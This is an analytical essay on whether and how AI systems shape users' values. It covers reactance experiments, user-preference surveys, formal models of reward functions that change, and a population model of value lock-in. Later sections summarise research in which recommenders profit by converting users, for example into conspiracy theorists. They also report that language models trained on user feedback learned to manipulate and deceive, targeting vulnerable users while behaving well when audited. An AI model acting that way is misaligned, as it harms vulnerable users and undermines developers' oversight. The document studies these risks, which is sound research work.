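Evidence that imposing a value can backfire comes from two experiments with students at the University of Toronto Scarborough, reported in *Ironic Effects of Antiprejudice Messages* (Legault, Gutsell and Inzlicht, 2011). In the first, 103 non-Black students read about what they believed was a new campus initiative. One group read a brochure that explained why reducing prejudice is worthwhile and emphasised choice. Another read a brochure that urged them to combat prejudice and comply with social norms. A third read only a definition of prejudice. All of them then completed a standard questionnaire on attitudes towards Black people.

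Students who read the autonomy-supporting brochure expressed less prejudice than those who read only the definition, and this difference accounted for 18 per cent of the variation in their scores. Students who read the controlling brochure expressed more prejudice than the definition-only group, but this difference accounted for 7 per cent of the variation and was only just statistically significant.

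The second experiment, with 109 students, disguised the influence as a survey. The autonomy group responded to statements such as "I value diversity" and then wrote about why being unprejudiced is enjoyable and important. The controlled group responded to statements such as "Prejudiced people are not well liked" and wrote about obligation and social expectations. A third group answered only neutral questions. The autonomy group again scored lower on prejudice than the neutral group, and the controlled group scored higher. These differences accounted for 10 and 11 per cent of the variation in scores. The same pattern appeared in a reaction-time test of how readily people associate Black and White faces with good and bad words, where the differences accounted for 9 and 6 per cent.

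Legault and colleagues conclude that urging people to comply with anti-prejudice standards is worse than doing nothing. Their results support this less firmly than the wording suggests. Each group had about 35 people, enough to reliably detect only fairly large effects, and two of the three comparisons between a controlling message and no message had p-values close to the 0.05 threshold. The first experiment also cast doubt on the proposed mechanism, which was that the controlling brochure would weaken students' inner motivation to avoid prejudice. Students who read it scored almost the same on the motivation scale as those who read only the definition (−2.54 and −2.57). Legault and colleagues suggest that the brochure provoked defiance directly, which is plausible, but they did not measure defiance.

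A preregistered replication, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, would help to settle the matter. FORRT, a network that promotes open and reproducible research, keeps an atlas of replication attempts. According to FORRT's *Has this study been replicated?*, the atlas covers more than 4,400 original findings. The list for the journal that published this finding, FORRT's *Psychological Science*, includes successful and failed replications of other findings from 2011 but none of this one. The atlas may have missed an attempt, especially an unpublished one. Still, employers and schools could act on this claim right away, so it needs more support than two small experiments from one university.

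### A larger test

*A global experiment on motivating social distancing during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2022) is the closest large test, though it concerned a different message. Researchers recruited 25,718 people in 89 countries between April and September 2020. Participants read a short message that promoted choice and gave reasons for keeping their distance, a forceful and shaming message, or no message. The researchers preregistered their predictions, including that the forceful message would do worse than no message. They also decided in advance to ignore effects smaller than 0.05 standard deviations, because a sample this large can make trivial differences statistically significant.

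The table sets the average scores beside those from the second Toronto experiment.

| Outcome | Controlling message | No message | Autonomy-supporting message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudice (Toronto, 2011) | 4.43 | 4.04 | 3.71 |
| Defiance (89 countries, 2022) | 2.79 | 2.79 | 2.54 |
| Controlled motivation (89 countries, 2022) | 4.68 | 4.34 | 4.58 |
| Intention to keep distance for a week (89 countries, 2022) | 5.54 | 5.60 | 5.56 |

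In Toronto, the controlling message raised prejudice by about 0.7 standard deviations. In the global experiment, it did not raise defiance compared with no message. The autonomy-supporting message reduced defiance, but only by about 0.16 standard deviations. Neither message changed people's intentions to keep their distance, which *The Psychological Science Accelerator's COVID-19 rapid-response dataset* describes as unexpected. Even the autonomy-supporting message increased controlled motivation compared with no message, so people may feel pressured even when they are told about a duty kindly.

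The global experiment counts against a general rule that controlling language makes people do the opposite. It supports the more modest claim that giving reasons and choices causes slightly less resentment than shaming does. But it does not refute the Toronto finding. People in the no-message group had already heard months of official instructions, some of them forceful, so one more paragraph could hardly add much defiance. Most participants also already valued social distancing highly, and reactance may be stronger when a message conflicts with what someone already thinks. The experiment also measured people's intentions rather than what they did.

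People's existing motives mattered far more than the messages. Those who personally valued social distancing were much less defiant and intended to keep it up for longer, while those who felt mainly pressured were more defiant. These are correlations, and they may partly reflect some people's general resentment of rules, but they fit the prediction that values people have internalised last longer than values they feel forced to follow.

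People can also mildly resent a message and still agree with it. Hachaturyan and colleagues randomly assigned 4,013 British adults to watch a cartoon about eating less sugar, one about sunscreen or one about earthquakes. On a scale from 1 to 5, reactance (resentment at being pressured) averaged about 1.99 after the sugar cartoon, 1.76 after the sunscreen one and 1.56 after the earthquake one. Viewers also found the sugar cartoon more threatening to their freedom, yet their agreement with its message averaged about 4.2 out of 5.

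### Schools and states

Schools have years to influence students, far longer than a cartoon of under four minutes. *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017), by Davide Cantoni and colleagues, examined how a new high-school curriculum affected political attitudes in China. The government introduced it in different provinces in different years between 2004 and 2010, so students of the same age could have used old or new textbooks depending on where they grew up. The researchers used government documents to identify the views the reform was meant to instil, then surveyed students at Peking University. By comparing changes between year groups in provinces that had and had not yet adopted the new textbooks, they could separate the curriculum's effect from differences between provinces and from national trends.

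The reform often succeeded. Students who had used the new textbooks viewed China's system of government more favourably, held different views about democracy and were more sceptical of free markets. The evidence on their behaviour was mixed. Students at an elite university may also absorb textbooks more thoroughly than most, and some may have given the answers they thought safe. But students taught from the old textbooks answered the same survey under the same government, so caution would explain the difference only if the new textbooks made students more cautious.

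East Germany provides a longer test. In *Good-bye Lenin (or Not?)* (2007), Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln compared East and West Germans after reunification. East Germans were more likely to want the state to provide for people, even after the economists accounted for their economic circumstances. The difference was greatest among older people, who had lived under communism longest. The difference was shrinking, but the economists estimated that it would take one to two generations to disappear. Schooling is only part of the explanation here. East Germans had also spent decades in an economy where the state provided jobs and pensions, and people may come to value an arrangement simply by living with it.

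Coercion had the opposite result in the United States. After the First World War, several states banned the teaching of German in elementary schools, partly to make the children of German immigrants more American. Vasiliki Fouka followed the affected children into adulthood in *Backlash* (2020). They were more likely than comparable German Americans to marry within their ethnic group and to give their own children distinctly German names, and less likely to volunteer for the American forces in the Second World War. These outcomes are more persuasive than questionnaire answers because they reflect decisions people made in their own lives, while an answer might express only irritation.

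The difference between these cases may lie partly in how visible the threat was, since reactance requires people to be aware of the freedom at stake. A language ban takes away something families know they already have, whereas a revised textbook adds material to a course that students must take anyway, and few of them compare it with the previous edition. Age does not explain the difference, because the American children were younger than the Chinese students and should have been easier to mould. Force does not explain it either, because the East German state was far more coercive than Ohio or Indiana.

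Access to other sources of values matters too. German American children had parents, churches and neighbours who could maintain at home what the school had banned. The Chinese students had fewer rival sources on how their country is governed, and East Germans lived for decades under one set of institutions. The comparison is only suggestive because the three studies differ in period, country and outcome, and no one has varied visibility and alternatives independently on such a scale. If both factors do matter, an AI system is closer to the textbook than to the ban, because it adds considerations to a conversation the user wanted, and she rarely sees what another system would have told her.

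### Reactions to AI systems

People report reactance to AI, but how much depends on the application. In *Exploring Peoples' Perception of Autonomy and Reactance in Everyday AI Interactions*, Sankaran, Zhang and colleagues (2021) showed 328 people short videos of someone using eight invented products, including a fitness coach, a thermostat and a social media feed. After each video, participants rated how much the system let the user make her own decisions, and how much reactance it might cause by annoying her or provoking her into doing the opposite. Reactance was highest for the social media feed, at 3.11 on a five-point scale, and lowest for the fitness coach, at 2.57. Participants complained that the feed was intrusive and restricted people to certain topics. They were happier to let software plan a route, and one thought algorithms did this better than human experience.

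Half the participants saw versions that explained their recommendations, and half saw versions that drew attention to the AI. Neither made an overall difference. Explanations increased perceived autonomy by about half a point for the car navigation system and reduced reactance to it, but they increased reactance to the thermostat by about a quarter of a point. Mentioning AI increased reactance to the film recommender.

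Participants rated how a stranger might feel and did not have to live with any of the systems. The sample was two-thirds male and mostly under 25. The cue about AI was also weak, because people who did not see it mostly assumed that the products used AI anyway. The study is better evidence of where people expect to feel threatened than of how they behave when a system restricts them.

Tone and reasons mattered more in *Don't touch that dial*, in which Heatherly, Baker and Canfield (2023) asked 500 Americans to imagine a smart thermostat announcing a change of temperature. The wording ranged from mild ("might") to commanding ("must"), and the new temperature was either within the participant's stated preferred range or two degrees below it. Some participants were also given a reason, in a sentence about the weather. Commanding language, an unwelcome temperature and the lack of a reason each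 increased reactance. When the temperature was unwelcome, participants who were given the reason were less annoyed and more willing to accept the change.

The weather report listed only an outdoor temperature of 50°F, moderate humidity and a light wind, which hardly justifies making someone's home colder than she wants it. If it reduced resistance anyway, people may relax when a system appears to explain itself, even if the explanation is poor. Explanations had the opposite effect in the thermostat study by Sankaran and colleagues, so designers cannot assume that explanations will either calm users or alarm them.

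None of these systems moralised or tried to change anyone's values. A chatbot that lectured its users would probably provoke some reactance, but two features of ordinary use could reduce it. First, users start the conversation. Sankaran and colleagues cite research by Pizzi and colleagues in which people reacted more strongly against a digital assistant when it initiated the interaction, and someone who asks whether she treated her brother badly has invited an answer. Second, chatbots sound like people, although the evidence that this helps is mixed. Some studies have found less reactance to human-like assistants, but Heatherly and colleagues describe an experiment by Ghazali and colleagues in which a robot that gave controlling advice provoked more reactance when it also moved its head and changed its expression. A warm manner may therefore make people more willing to accept advice but less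 willing to accept commands.

Open persuasion by an AI does not generally backfire. The AI systems that Hackenburg and colleagues tested raised average agreement with the policies they argued for. A minority may still have felt reactance and moved the other way, but the result shows that reactance was too weak to protect most people's opinions from a well-informed opponent.

Research on warnings may also explain why warnings failed to protect people from slanted writing assistants. Fransen and colleagues report that a warning encourages people to think of counterarguments, and that it works better when it comes some time before the message, because people can prepare. Someone writing with an AI has no time to prepare, and the half-sentence it suggests gives her little to argue against. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it suggests that people need an identifiable claim and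 some time to think in order to resist, and AI products often provide neither.

### What users say they want

Many people dislike the idea of an AI that tries to influence them. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 short written answers from people in 75 countries about how a language model should behave. About 18 per cent opposed a model that influences users or is biased, the most unpopular trait in the study. Only 12 people asked for it. Some opponents wanted the AI to leave decisions to the human, and others wanted it to be neutral.

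The study grouped the wish to make up one's own mind, which is a concern for autonomy, with the wish for an unbiased source, which is mainly a concern for accuracy. Respondents also disagreed about which way the models lean, with some complaining of a Western or white male viewpoint and others of a "woke" one. Some of them may object only to influence from the other side, rather than to influence in general. Classifying the answers also required judgment, and two people who independently classified a sample reached only moderate agreement.

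When people have to choose between principles, autonomy ranks low. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to repeatedly choose between two AI systems for medical care, bank loans or education, each with four of eleven ethical principles. From these choices, the researchers estimated a weight for each principle, with solidarity set to zero. The difference between two weights gives the probability of choosing one over the other, using the same formula as reward models in RLHF.

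Privacy had the highest weight, at 0.226, while freedom and autonomy ranked ninth of the eleven principles, at 0.049. By this formula, people would choose a system with privacy over an otherwise identical one with solidarity about 56 per cent of the time, but would choose one with freedom and autonomy over the same alternative only about 51 per cent of the time. Chinese participants gave autonomy significantly less weight than the sample as a whole. Carroll and colleagues also found that the largest group, 47 per cent of participants, showed no particular preference for any principle except responsibility.

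The two studies are compatible. Carroll and colleagues asked about diagnoses and loans, where a patient or borrower may care more about being treated fairly than about being left to decide. "Freedom and autonomy" is also an abstract label, while an AI that tries to change your opinions is easy to picture and dislike. Privacy and transparency may also partly protect autonomy, so someone can choose them for that reason. Even so, the results make it hard to claim that users everywhere put autonomy first.

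### From resistance to a moral limit

A defender of autonomy can use this evidence to make a serious argument. People resent pressure even when they accept the message and stand to gain from following it, as viewers of the sugar cartoon did. So they care about deciding for themselves as well as about the content of the advice. If this desire is deep and common, developers who care about users' interests have a reason to respect it, and a system that imposes values on people wrongs them even when the values are good.

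The evidence suggests that many people care about how they come by their values as well as which values they have, and an account of what is good for people should not ignore that. But resistance is an unreliable sign of this concern, since reluctance to change and fear of deception also cause resistance. The Toronto students who became more prejudiced may have been defending their independence, or they may have disliked being accused of something.

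People also resist justified influence. Drivers have resented seat-belt laws, and restaurant owners once resented having to serve customers of every race. Their resentment may have been sincere, and may even have expressed concern for their own autonomy, but it did not show that anyone had wronged them. Whether they were wronged depends on what they were entitled to decide for themselves, which a reactance score does not measure.

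Another version of the argument is that developers have a practical reason not to impose values if doing so provokes a backlash, or if the values disappear as soon as the pressure stops. This is good advice where those conditions hold, but the size of any backlash is uncertain, and the Chinese curriculum shows that imposing values does not always provoke one. More importantly, the argument applies only to methods that fail, so it gives no grounds for objecting to a developer who finds a way to instil values without provoking anyone.

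Research on reactance often looks for ways to reduce people's resistance to persuasion. Hachaturyan and colleagues tried a child as the narrator of their cartoon about sugar because viewers might see her as harmless and free of ulterior motives, but viewers reacted about as much as they did to a doctor. They also note that stories can persuade better than direct instructions because stories hide the intent to persuade. Their purpose was to improve people's diets, and few would object to the cartoon. But hiding the intent to persuade generally seems to make influence less acceptable, even when it reduces resistance, which suggests that resistance isn't what makes influence wrong.

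Even influence that psychologists call autonomy-supporting may fail to respect autonomy. In the second Toronto experiment, students in the autonomy group could only agree "at least somewhat" or disagree completely with statements about diversity. Legault and colleagues chose these options to make agreement easier and presented the exercise as a survey. The students felt more self-determined afterwards, but they did not know anyone was trying to change their attitudes. An assistant could influence Ana in the same way by asking her to list what she finds satisfying about ambition.

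For the same reason, resistance cannot be the main safeguard against AI influence. People cannot resist a shift in emphasis that they do not notice, like the one Rahman and colleagues measured, and users who ask Claude for moral verdicts and approve of them do not want to resist. Treating a lack of complaints as permission would give the least protection to the people a system had influenced most.

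A moral limit therefore needs the premise that people have a claim to settle their own values, even when someone else could settle them without their objecting. These experiments cannot establish that premise. It must also cover people who give autonomy little weight when choosing between products, or the limit would depend on consumer preferences. Ana enjoyed her two weeks of conversations and never felt any pressure, so the limit protects her only if some such premise is true.

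## Why might a system trained to satisfy people's preferences change them?

A system trained to satisfy people can score well by giving them what they want, or by changing what they want into something easier to supply. Most training methods treat preferences as fixed, so they don't distinguish between the two. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model that does distinguish between them, and used it to work out which kinds of training would reward a system for changing its users' preferences.

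In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. If the developer trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing people's worries about their health satisfies them more than repeatedly encouraging them to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling content about it, though this would have horrified her when she made the request.

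### Preferences that can change

Reinforcement learning usually represents a task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system observes the state of the world and chooses an action. The action affects the next state and earns a reward, a number that measures how good the result is. The best policy, or rule for choosing actions, has the highest expected total reward over a set number of steps, called the horizon. The reward function, which assigns the rewards, never changes.

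Carroll and colleagues let it change. Their main example is Bob, who uses an AI system that can show him conspiracy theories. At present he would hate to see them, but if the system shows him some, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants more. A dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five elements:

| Element | Meaning | In Bob's case |
|---|---|---|
| S | The possible states of the outside world | Only one |
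| Θ | The person's possible cognitive states, each written θ | Natural and influenced |
| A | The system's possible actions | Show conspiracy theories, or do nothing |
| T | The probabilities of what comes next, given the present states and the action | Showing theories makes Bob influenced, and doing nothing makes him natural |
| R_θ | The rewards that a person in cognitive state θ assigns | Natural Bob rates theories very low, and influenced Bob rates them very high |

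The model differs from the standard one in Θ and T. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, taken in world state s with the person in cognitive state θ, leads to world state s′ and cognitive state θ′. The system's actions can therefore change the cognitive state of the person who rates them.

Carroll and colleagues define a cognitive state as everything that affects how someone would rate an outcome, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences. They use this broad definition because the methods that infer reward functions from people's behaviour don't separate these influences. Someone who clicks on a misleading headline appears to prefer misleading headlines. A system that changes someone's reward function may therefore have changed a value, corrected a false belief or merely put them in a bad mood.

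A policy is optimal with respect to a cognitive state θ if it maximises the expected total of R_θ over all steps, including those at which the person is in a different cognitive state. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach. Bob's situation is ambiguous because natural Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while influenced Bob wants it always to show them, even if he stopped being one.

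### When influence pays

These are the rewards at each step:

| Bob's cognitive state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

One way to add up the rewards is to have Bob rate each step using the preferences he has at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward, and over a horizon of H steps it is the sum of R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1) from t = 0 to t = H − 1. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning maximise something similar, because they count clicks and other engagement as they occur.

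Bob starts in his natural state. If the system shows him conspiracy theories, it earns −100 at the first step and 100 at every step after that, a total of 100H − 200. If it does nothing, it earns 10H.

| Horizon | Always do nothing | Always show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 10 | −100 |
| 2 steps | 20 | 0 |
| 3 steps | 30 | 100 |
| 10 steps | 100 | 800 |

Influencing people's preferences gives the system a higher total reward when its planning horizon is three or more steps. The paper's main text gives the same threshold. Two tables in its appendix imply a lower one, but these rewards don't support it.

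Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist loses the system some reward once but gains it more at every later step. Theorem 1 generalises this to cases where a person has only two possible reward functions, the result of every action is certain, and a change from the old reward function to the new one is permanent. If the changed person could go on giving a higher average reward than the unchanged person ever would, then over a long enough horizon every policy that maximises real-time reward will change the person. This is because the reward lost in making the change is fixed, while the advantage grows with each step and eventually exceeds the loss. The theorem does not formally cover Bob, since he reverts to his natural state when the system does nothing, but the arithmetic is similar.

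Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes a person's reward function develop differently than it would if the system did nothing. This definition includes side effects, so a system can have such an incentive without representing the person's preferences or planning to change them.

Bob's higher ratings as a conspiracy theorist don't necessarily mean he is more satisfied, since he may just rate more generously than before. Defending the system on the grounds that his later satisfaction is worth one unpleasant step therefore assumes that both versions of him rate on the same scale. Carroll and colleagues show how much depends on this assumption with an example of a person whose old and new versions both want the system to do nothing. The old version rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the new version rates them at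 25 and 20. Over three steps, leaving the person alone earns 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Maximising real-time reward would therefore go against the wishes of both versions, simply because the new one gives higher ratings.

### Whose ratings should count?

Carroll and colleagues compare real-time reward with seven alternatives. Besides Bob, they consider Derek, an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He is not pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lived as a poet, he would dislike it.

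| Objective | Who rates each step | Best policy for Bob, if he starts natural | Best policy for Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that step | Influence him, from three steps | Leave him alone |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Influence him | Encourage him until the last step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as he would have been without the system | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
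| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, but the system may not influence him | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person now, counting only the next step | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Privileged reward | One version chosen as correct (here natural Bob and ambitious Derek) | Leave him alone | Encourage him |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version, each with a veto | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

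Final reward judges a whole experience by the preferences the person has at the end. This allows for hindsight, since people often understand an experience better once it is over. A student may be glad she took a course she hated at the time. But if the system has changed the person's preferences along the way, this objective gives it even more reason to influence them than real-time reward does. Once influenced, Bob rates his own conversion at 100, so the initial penalty disappears and influencing him increases the total reward even over a single step.

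Carroll and colleagues liken RLHF to final reward, because raters judge an answer after they have read it. If the answer flattered them, sounded too certain or left out something unwelcome, they judge it in the frame of mind it produced. The comparison is loose, since Carroll and colleagues also list RLHF under myopic reward and say that all such correspondences depend on simplifications. The raters are also often paid annotators rather than the people who will use the product. Standard RLHF therefore rewards a model for winning over a rater within one answer, which is a weaker incentive than one to change a user's values over several months. Training on users' own ratings of long conversations would strengthen the incentive to change their values.

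An initial-reward objective, which judges the system by the preferences a person has at the start, protects those preferences from the system. A developer comes close to this by learning a reward model once and then training a chatbot against it over long simulated conversations. The danger is lock-in, in which present values become so entrenched that the person is unlikely to revise them later. Suppose the developer learns Bob's reward function after he has become a conspiracy theorist. The policy that scores best by that function is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he happened to return to his natural state and stopped believing them, the system would score best by converting him again, even if he objected. Relearning his preferences every few months might not help, because Bob would still be a conspiracy theorist and would ask for the same thing.

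A system can lock in someone's preferences without persuasion, by controlling what they can try. Carroll and colleagues imagine a robot that helps someone play the cooking game Overcooked. At first she likes only delivering plates, but doing a task makes her like it more. A robot that maximises her initial reward has reason to stop her from ever delivering an onion, in case she comes to enjoy it. A robot that maximises real-time reward has reason to block the plates until she takes up onions instead, because every dish needs three onions and only one plate.

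Derek's case shows that optimizing initial reward can also change a person's preferences. Ambitious Derek rates a poet's life highly, so the assistant does best by pushing him into it and keeping him there, even though he will then rate every step at −10. Carroll and colleagues consider this outcome undesirable but acknowledge that readers may object to such labels. The objection has some merit here. Derek wanted to write even if it made him unhappy, and a proceduralist might say that the assistant respects his autonomy by helping him do what he endorses. The objection is weaker once he has lost the ambition and the assistant still keeps him writing.

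Natural shifts reward is meant to avoid lock-in by using the ratings of the person Bob would have become without the system. This lets him grow up or change his mind in the ordinary way. But it doesn't reward the system for helping him improve on that course, which is the purpose of a tutor or a therapist. It also doesn't protect Derek, because without the assistant he would have remained ambitious, and the ambitious Derek gives higher ratings to being pushed.

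The constrained objective lets the system maximise real-time reward only with policies that leave the person's cognitive states to develop as they would have anyway. In most of the paper's examples, the only such policy is to do nothing. This rule would severely restrict a chatbot. If beliefs count as part of a cognitive state, even correctly answering a question about tax could break it.

Under myopic reward, only immediate results count, so the system has no incentive to accept a loss now to convert Bob. But it can still be rewarded for some kinds of influence, such as clickbait, which earns a click at once and damages the user's trust later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly because short ones leave out this later damage. However, a longer horizon can also reward the system for building an addictive habit that would not increase reward within one step.

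It can also be hard to tell whether a system is myopic. A recommender may choose one video at a time but rank each by the predicted length of the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that if engineers repeatedly deploy such a recommender and retrain its predictions on the results, it approaches the policy that long-horizon reinforcement learning would find. The proof assumes accurate predictions and a stable environment, neither of which is likely in practice.

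Privileged reward always uses the ratings of one version of the person, such as the one who is fully informed and thinking clearly. The results will be good if the developer chooses well. But in choosing, the developer has already decided which values have authority, and someone has to justify that decision. If the developer chose ambitious Derek, the assistant would again turn him into a poet who wishes he were not one.

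### Unambiguous desirability

Only two of the eight objectives lead the system to influence neither Bob nor Derek. The constrained objective forbids influence, whereas unambiguous desirability allows only influence that every version of the person would accept. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable version θ of the person, where EU_θ is the expected total reward as judged by θ and π_noop is the policy of always doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, Carroll and colleagues choose one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one version of the person without being worse for another.

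Inaction always passes, and often it is the only option that does. Each time the system shows Bob a conspiracy theory, natural Bob's total is 110 points lower than if the system had done nothing, so he vetoes every policy that ever shows one. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when only inaction passes, developers should consider whether to build the system.

They also give a case in which the standard allows more. Taylor cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and every version of Taylor agrees that remaining stuck is the worst outcome. The standard therefore allows the system to persuade Taylor to take up either career. But it doesn't determine which one, so the choice could depend on an arbitrary feature of the system. Taylor would benefit but still have reason to complain that someone else had made the choice.

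Another difficulty is that every reachable version of a person gets a veto, including versions that only manipulation could produce. A more persuasive system can reach more versions, so it is permitted to do less. Caution about very persuasive systems is sensible, but it is odd to base it on the objections of versions nobody intends to create, such as a fanatic.

For Ana, the pharmacist deciding whether to move for a job, the standard gives fairly plausible results. The version of her who puts her career first and the version who puts her relationship first would probably both want to know that the relocation allowance ends after a year, so the assistant could tell her. But it could not praise her ambition to sway her decision, because the version who values the relationship more would prefer that it say nothing. This assumes that the assistant can tell which versions of herself Ana could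 become and how each would rate an answer, and that doing nothing is a clear alternative, which is doubtful once she has asked a question.

### The same numbers with opposite judgments

Most people will feel that the system wrongs Bob, but that judgment does not follow from the mathematics. Carroll and colleagues show this with the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which would energise her, or do nothing, which would leave her tired. Tired Diana rates a nudge at −100 and inaction at 10, while energised Diana rates a nudge at 100 and inaction at −100. Her case is mathematically identical to Bob's, yet many people would approve of the nudge.

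If the right policy is to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, no objective that uses only these rewards and transitions can get both cases right. The model omits relevant facts, such as whether Diana signed up for the nudges or whether the theories Bob sees are false. Carroll and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on such omissions, but they doubt that developers could list and measure every relevant fact for a system that can discuss any topic with anyone.

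They also suggest letting people rate the change itself, so that Bob could object to becoming a conspiracy theorist as well as to seeing the content. This would bring the model closer to accounts of autonomy based on what a person endorses, but it would have the same main problem, since Bob may endorse his conversion once he has been influenced. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose constraints of this kind, including reflective endorsement and a bound on influence, with stricter requirements for systems that influence people more. Choosing the constraints requires a moral account of which changes are legitimate.

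### Effects across a population

Lock-in could have wider effects if most people relied on personal assistants. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, modelled a society in which everyone has one. Their model represents a user's values as a point V, the assistant's picture of those values as a point M, and the values that best suit current social conditions as a point E. For a single user without friends or random changes of mind, two equations describe the rates of change:

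dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

The user learns from experience at rate w, which moves her towards E. The assistant updates its picture of her at rate λ, so that picture is an average of her past values. It pulls her back towards them with strength α, which Tomašev and colleagues call alignment strength. (The name is unusual, since α measures the assistant's influence on the user.)

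If social conditions change at a steady speed v, the user trails them by (1 + α/λ)v/w. With the paper's default values of 0.05 for w and 0.1 for both λ and α, she is 40 time steps behind, compared with 20 if the assistant had no influence. Raising the assistant's influence, α, to 0.5 leaves her 120 steps behind. An assistant that learns faster (a higher λ) reduces the delay because it pulls her towards a more recent version of herself.

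The distance between the user and her assistant settles at v/λ, however strong the influence is, so she has no growing disagreement to alert her to a problem. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, in which the user keeps relying on an assistant that matches her while both fall behind. In a simulation of a sudden, extreme change in conditions, a population with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with α = 0.5 remained poorly adapted and kept using its assistants heavily.

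The delay can also slow social change. If institutions adjust to people's current values at a rate κ, social conditions change at 1 / (1 + (κ/w)(1 + α/λ)) of the speed that outside forces such as new technology would otherwise produce. When κ equals w, they change at half that speed if the assistants have no influence (α = 0) and at a third of it if α equals λ.

The model also predicts that distinct groups can converge on an average that suits none of them. In the basic version, social pressure causes this rather than AI, because the assistants stop pulling on their users once they have caught up with them. In an extended version that adds values written by a developer, the assistants draw everyone together even when social pressure is weak.

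These results show what would follow if assistants pulled people towards their past values. They are not evidence that assistants do so, because Tomašev and colleagues assumed the pull in their equations. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, conversations with chatbots moved participants on average towards the values of achievement and power, which does not look like a pull towards each person's own past values. An assistant might have both effects, but the model represents only the pull.

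The model also treats movement towards E as an improvement. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that conditions can change for the worse, for instance when human rights protections erode, and that an attachment to older values might then protect people. They propose weakening the assistant's influence, and speeding up its learning, when a user's values no longer fit her circumstances. A developer would then need some measure of which values fit the circumstances, and by that measure someone who resists an unjust social norm would be badly adapted.

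### Evidence from trained language models

A theoretical model can show that a system has an incentive to change people's preferences, but not that deployed systems act on it. Carroll and colleagues assume that the system knows every reward function and how each one changes, and their examples show only that an objective can fail. In practice, training may never produce a policy that influences people, or developers may remove it with further training.

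Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether language models learn to manipulate people for approval. They used reinforcement learning to reward models for positive feedback, such as a thumbs up, from simulated users in settings that resembled ordinary chatbot use. The models had already received safety training (Carroll, 2024, *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*), but they reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. When only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to such tactics, the models learned to identify and target those users and behaved appropriately with everyone else. A developer who checked a hundred random conversations would expect only two with a vulnerable user, and might easily miss the problem.

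This is good evidence that training on user feedback can produce manipulation nobody asked for. Because the researchers simulated the feedback, it does not show how often real users would reward the same behaviour. It also does not show that the models changed what anyone values. Bob's system profits by creating a new desire, but a model can also earn a thumbs up by exploiting a weakness a person already has, as a dealer does with an addict, without changing the person's reward function.

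People's ratings can change, as the argument assumes. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports experiments in which researchers shifted the preferences participants expressed, either by training them to compare options in a particular way or by rewording the question. The researchers wanted to make the ratings easier for an algorithm to interpret. Their results support the claim that ratings are malleable, but do not test whether training teaches a model to exploit this, because the researchers, not a trained model, influenced the participants.

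Evidence from Claude, a commercial system, is mixed. Users rated potentially disempowering conversations more favourably than usual, but such answers did not become much more common when Sharma and colleagues used one of Claude's reward models to select answers. Selecting among finished answers is a much weaker form of optimisation than reinforcement learning, so this result does not rule out that training could make such answers more common. It does suggest that a developer's reward model need not give high scores to the answers that users mark with a thumbs-up.

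A direct test would compare versions of the same model that differ only in the ratings they learned from, such as users' immediate reactions or their judgments a month later. Researchers would randomly assign people to the versions and use questions unrelated to the conversations to measure their values before and after several weeks of use. They would also have to find out how each person's values had changed, because a user who had learned something could give the same answers as one the model had worn down.

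## What are the arguments that autonomy limits value-shaping by AI?

The claim that autonomy limits value-shaping by AI needs a moral premise, which experiments and models of training cannot supply. Four arguments each offer one, appealing to respect for people's reasoning, the origin of their values, freedom from other people's power, and the possibility of being mistaken. A developer could fully meet the requirements of one argument and still be at fault under another.

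### Respect for people's reasoning

Kant held that nobody may treat a person merely as a means. Applied to AI, the argument runs:

1. People can set their own ends and act for reasons, and respecting them requires engaging with that ability.
2. Someone who changes a person's values by bypassing or exploiting her reasoning treats her as a means.
3. Developers can build AI systems that change people's values in this way.
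4. Developers who do so therefore fail to respect those people, even if the new values are good.

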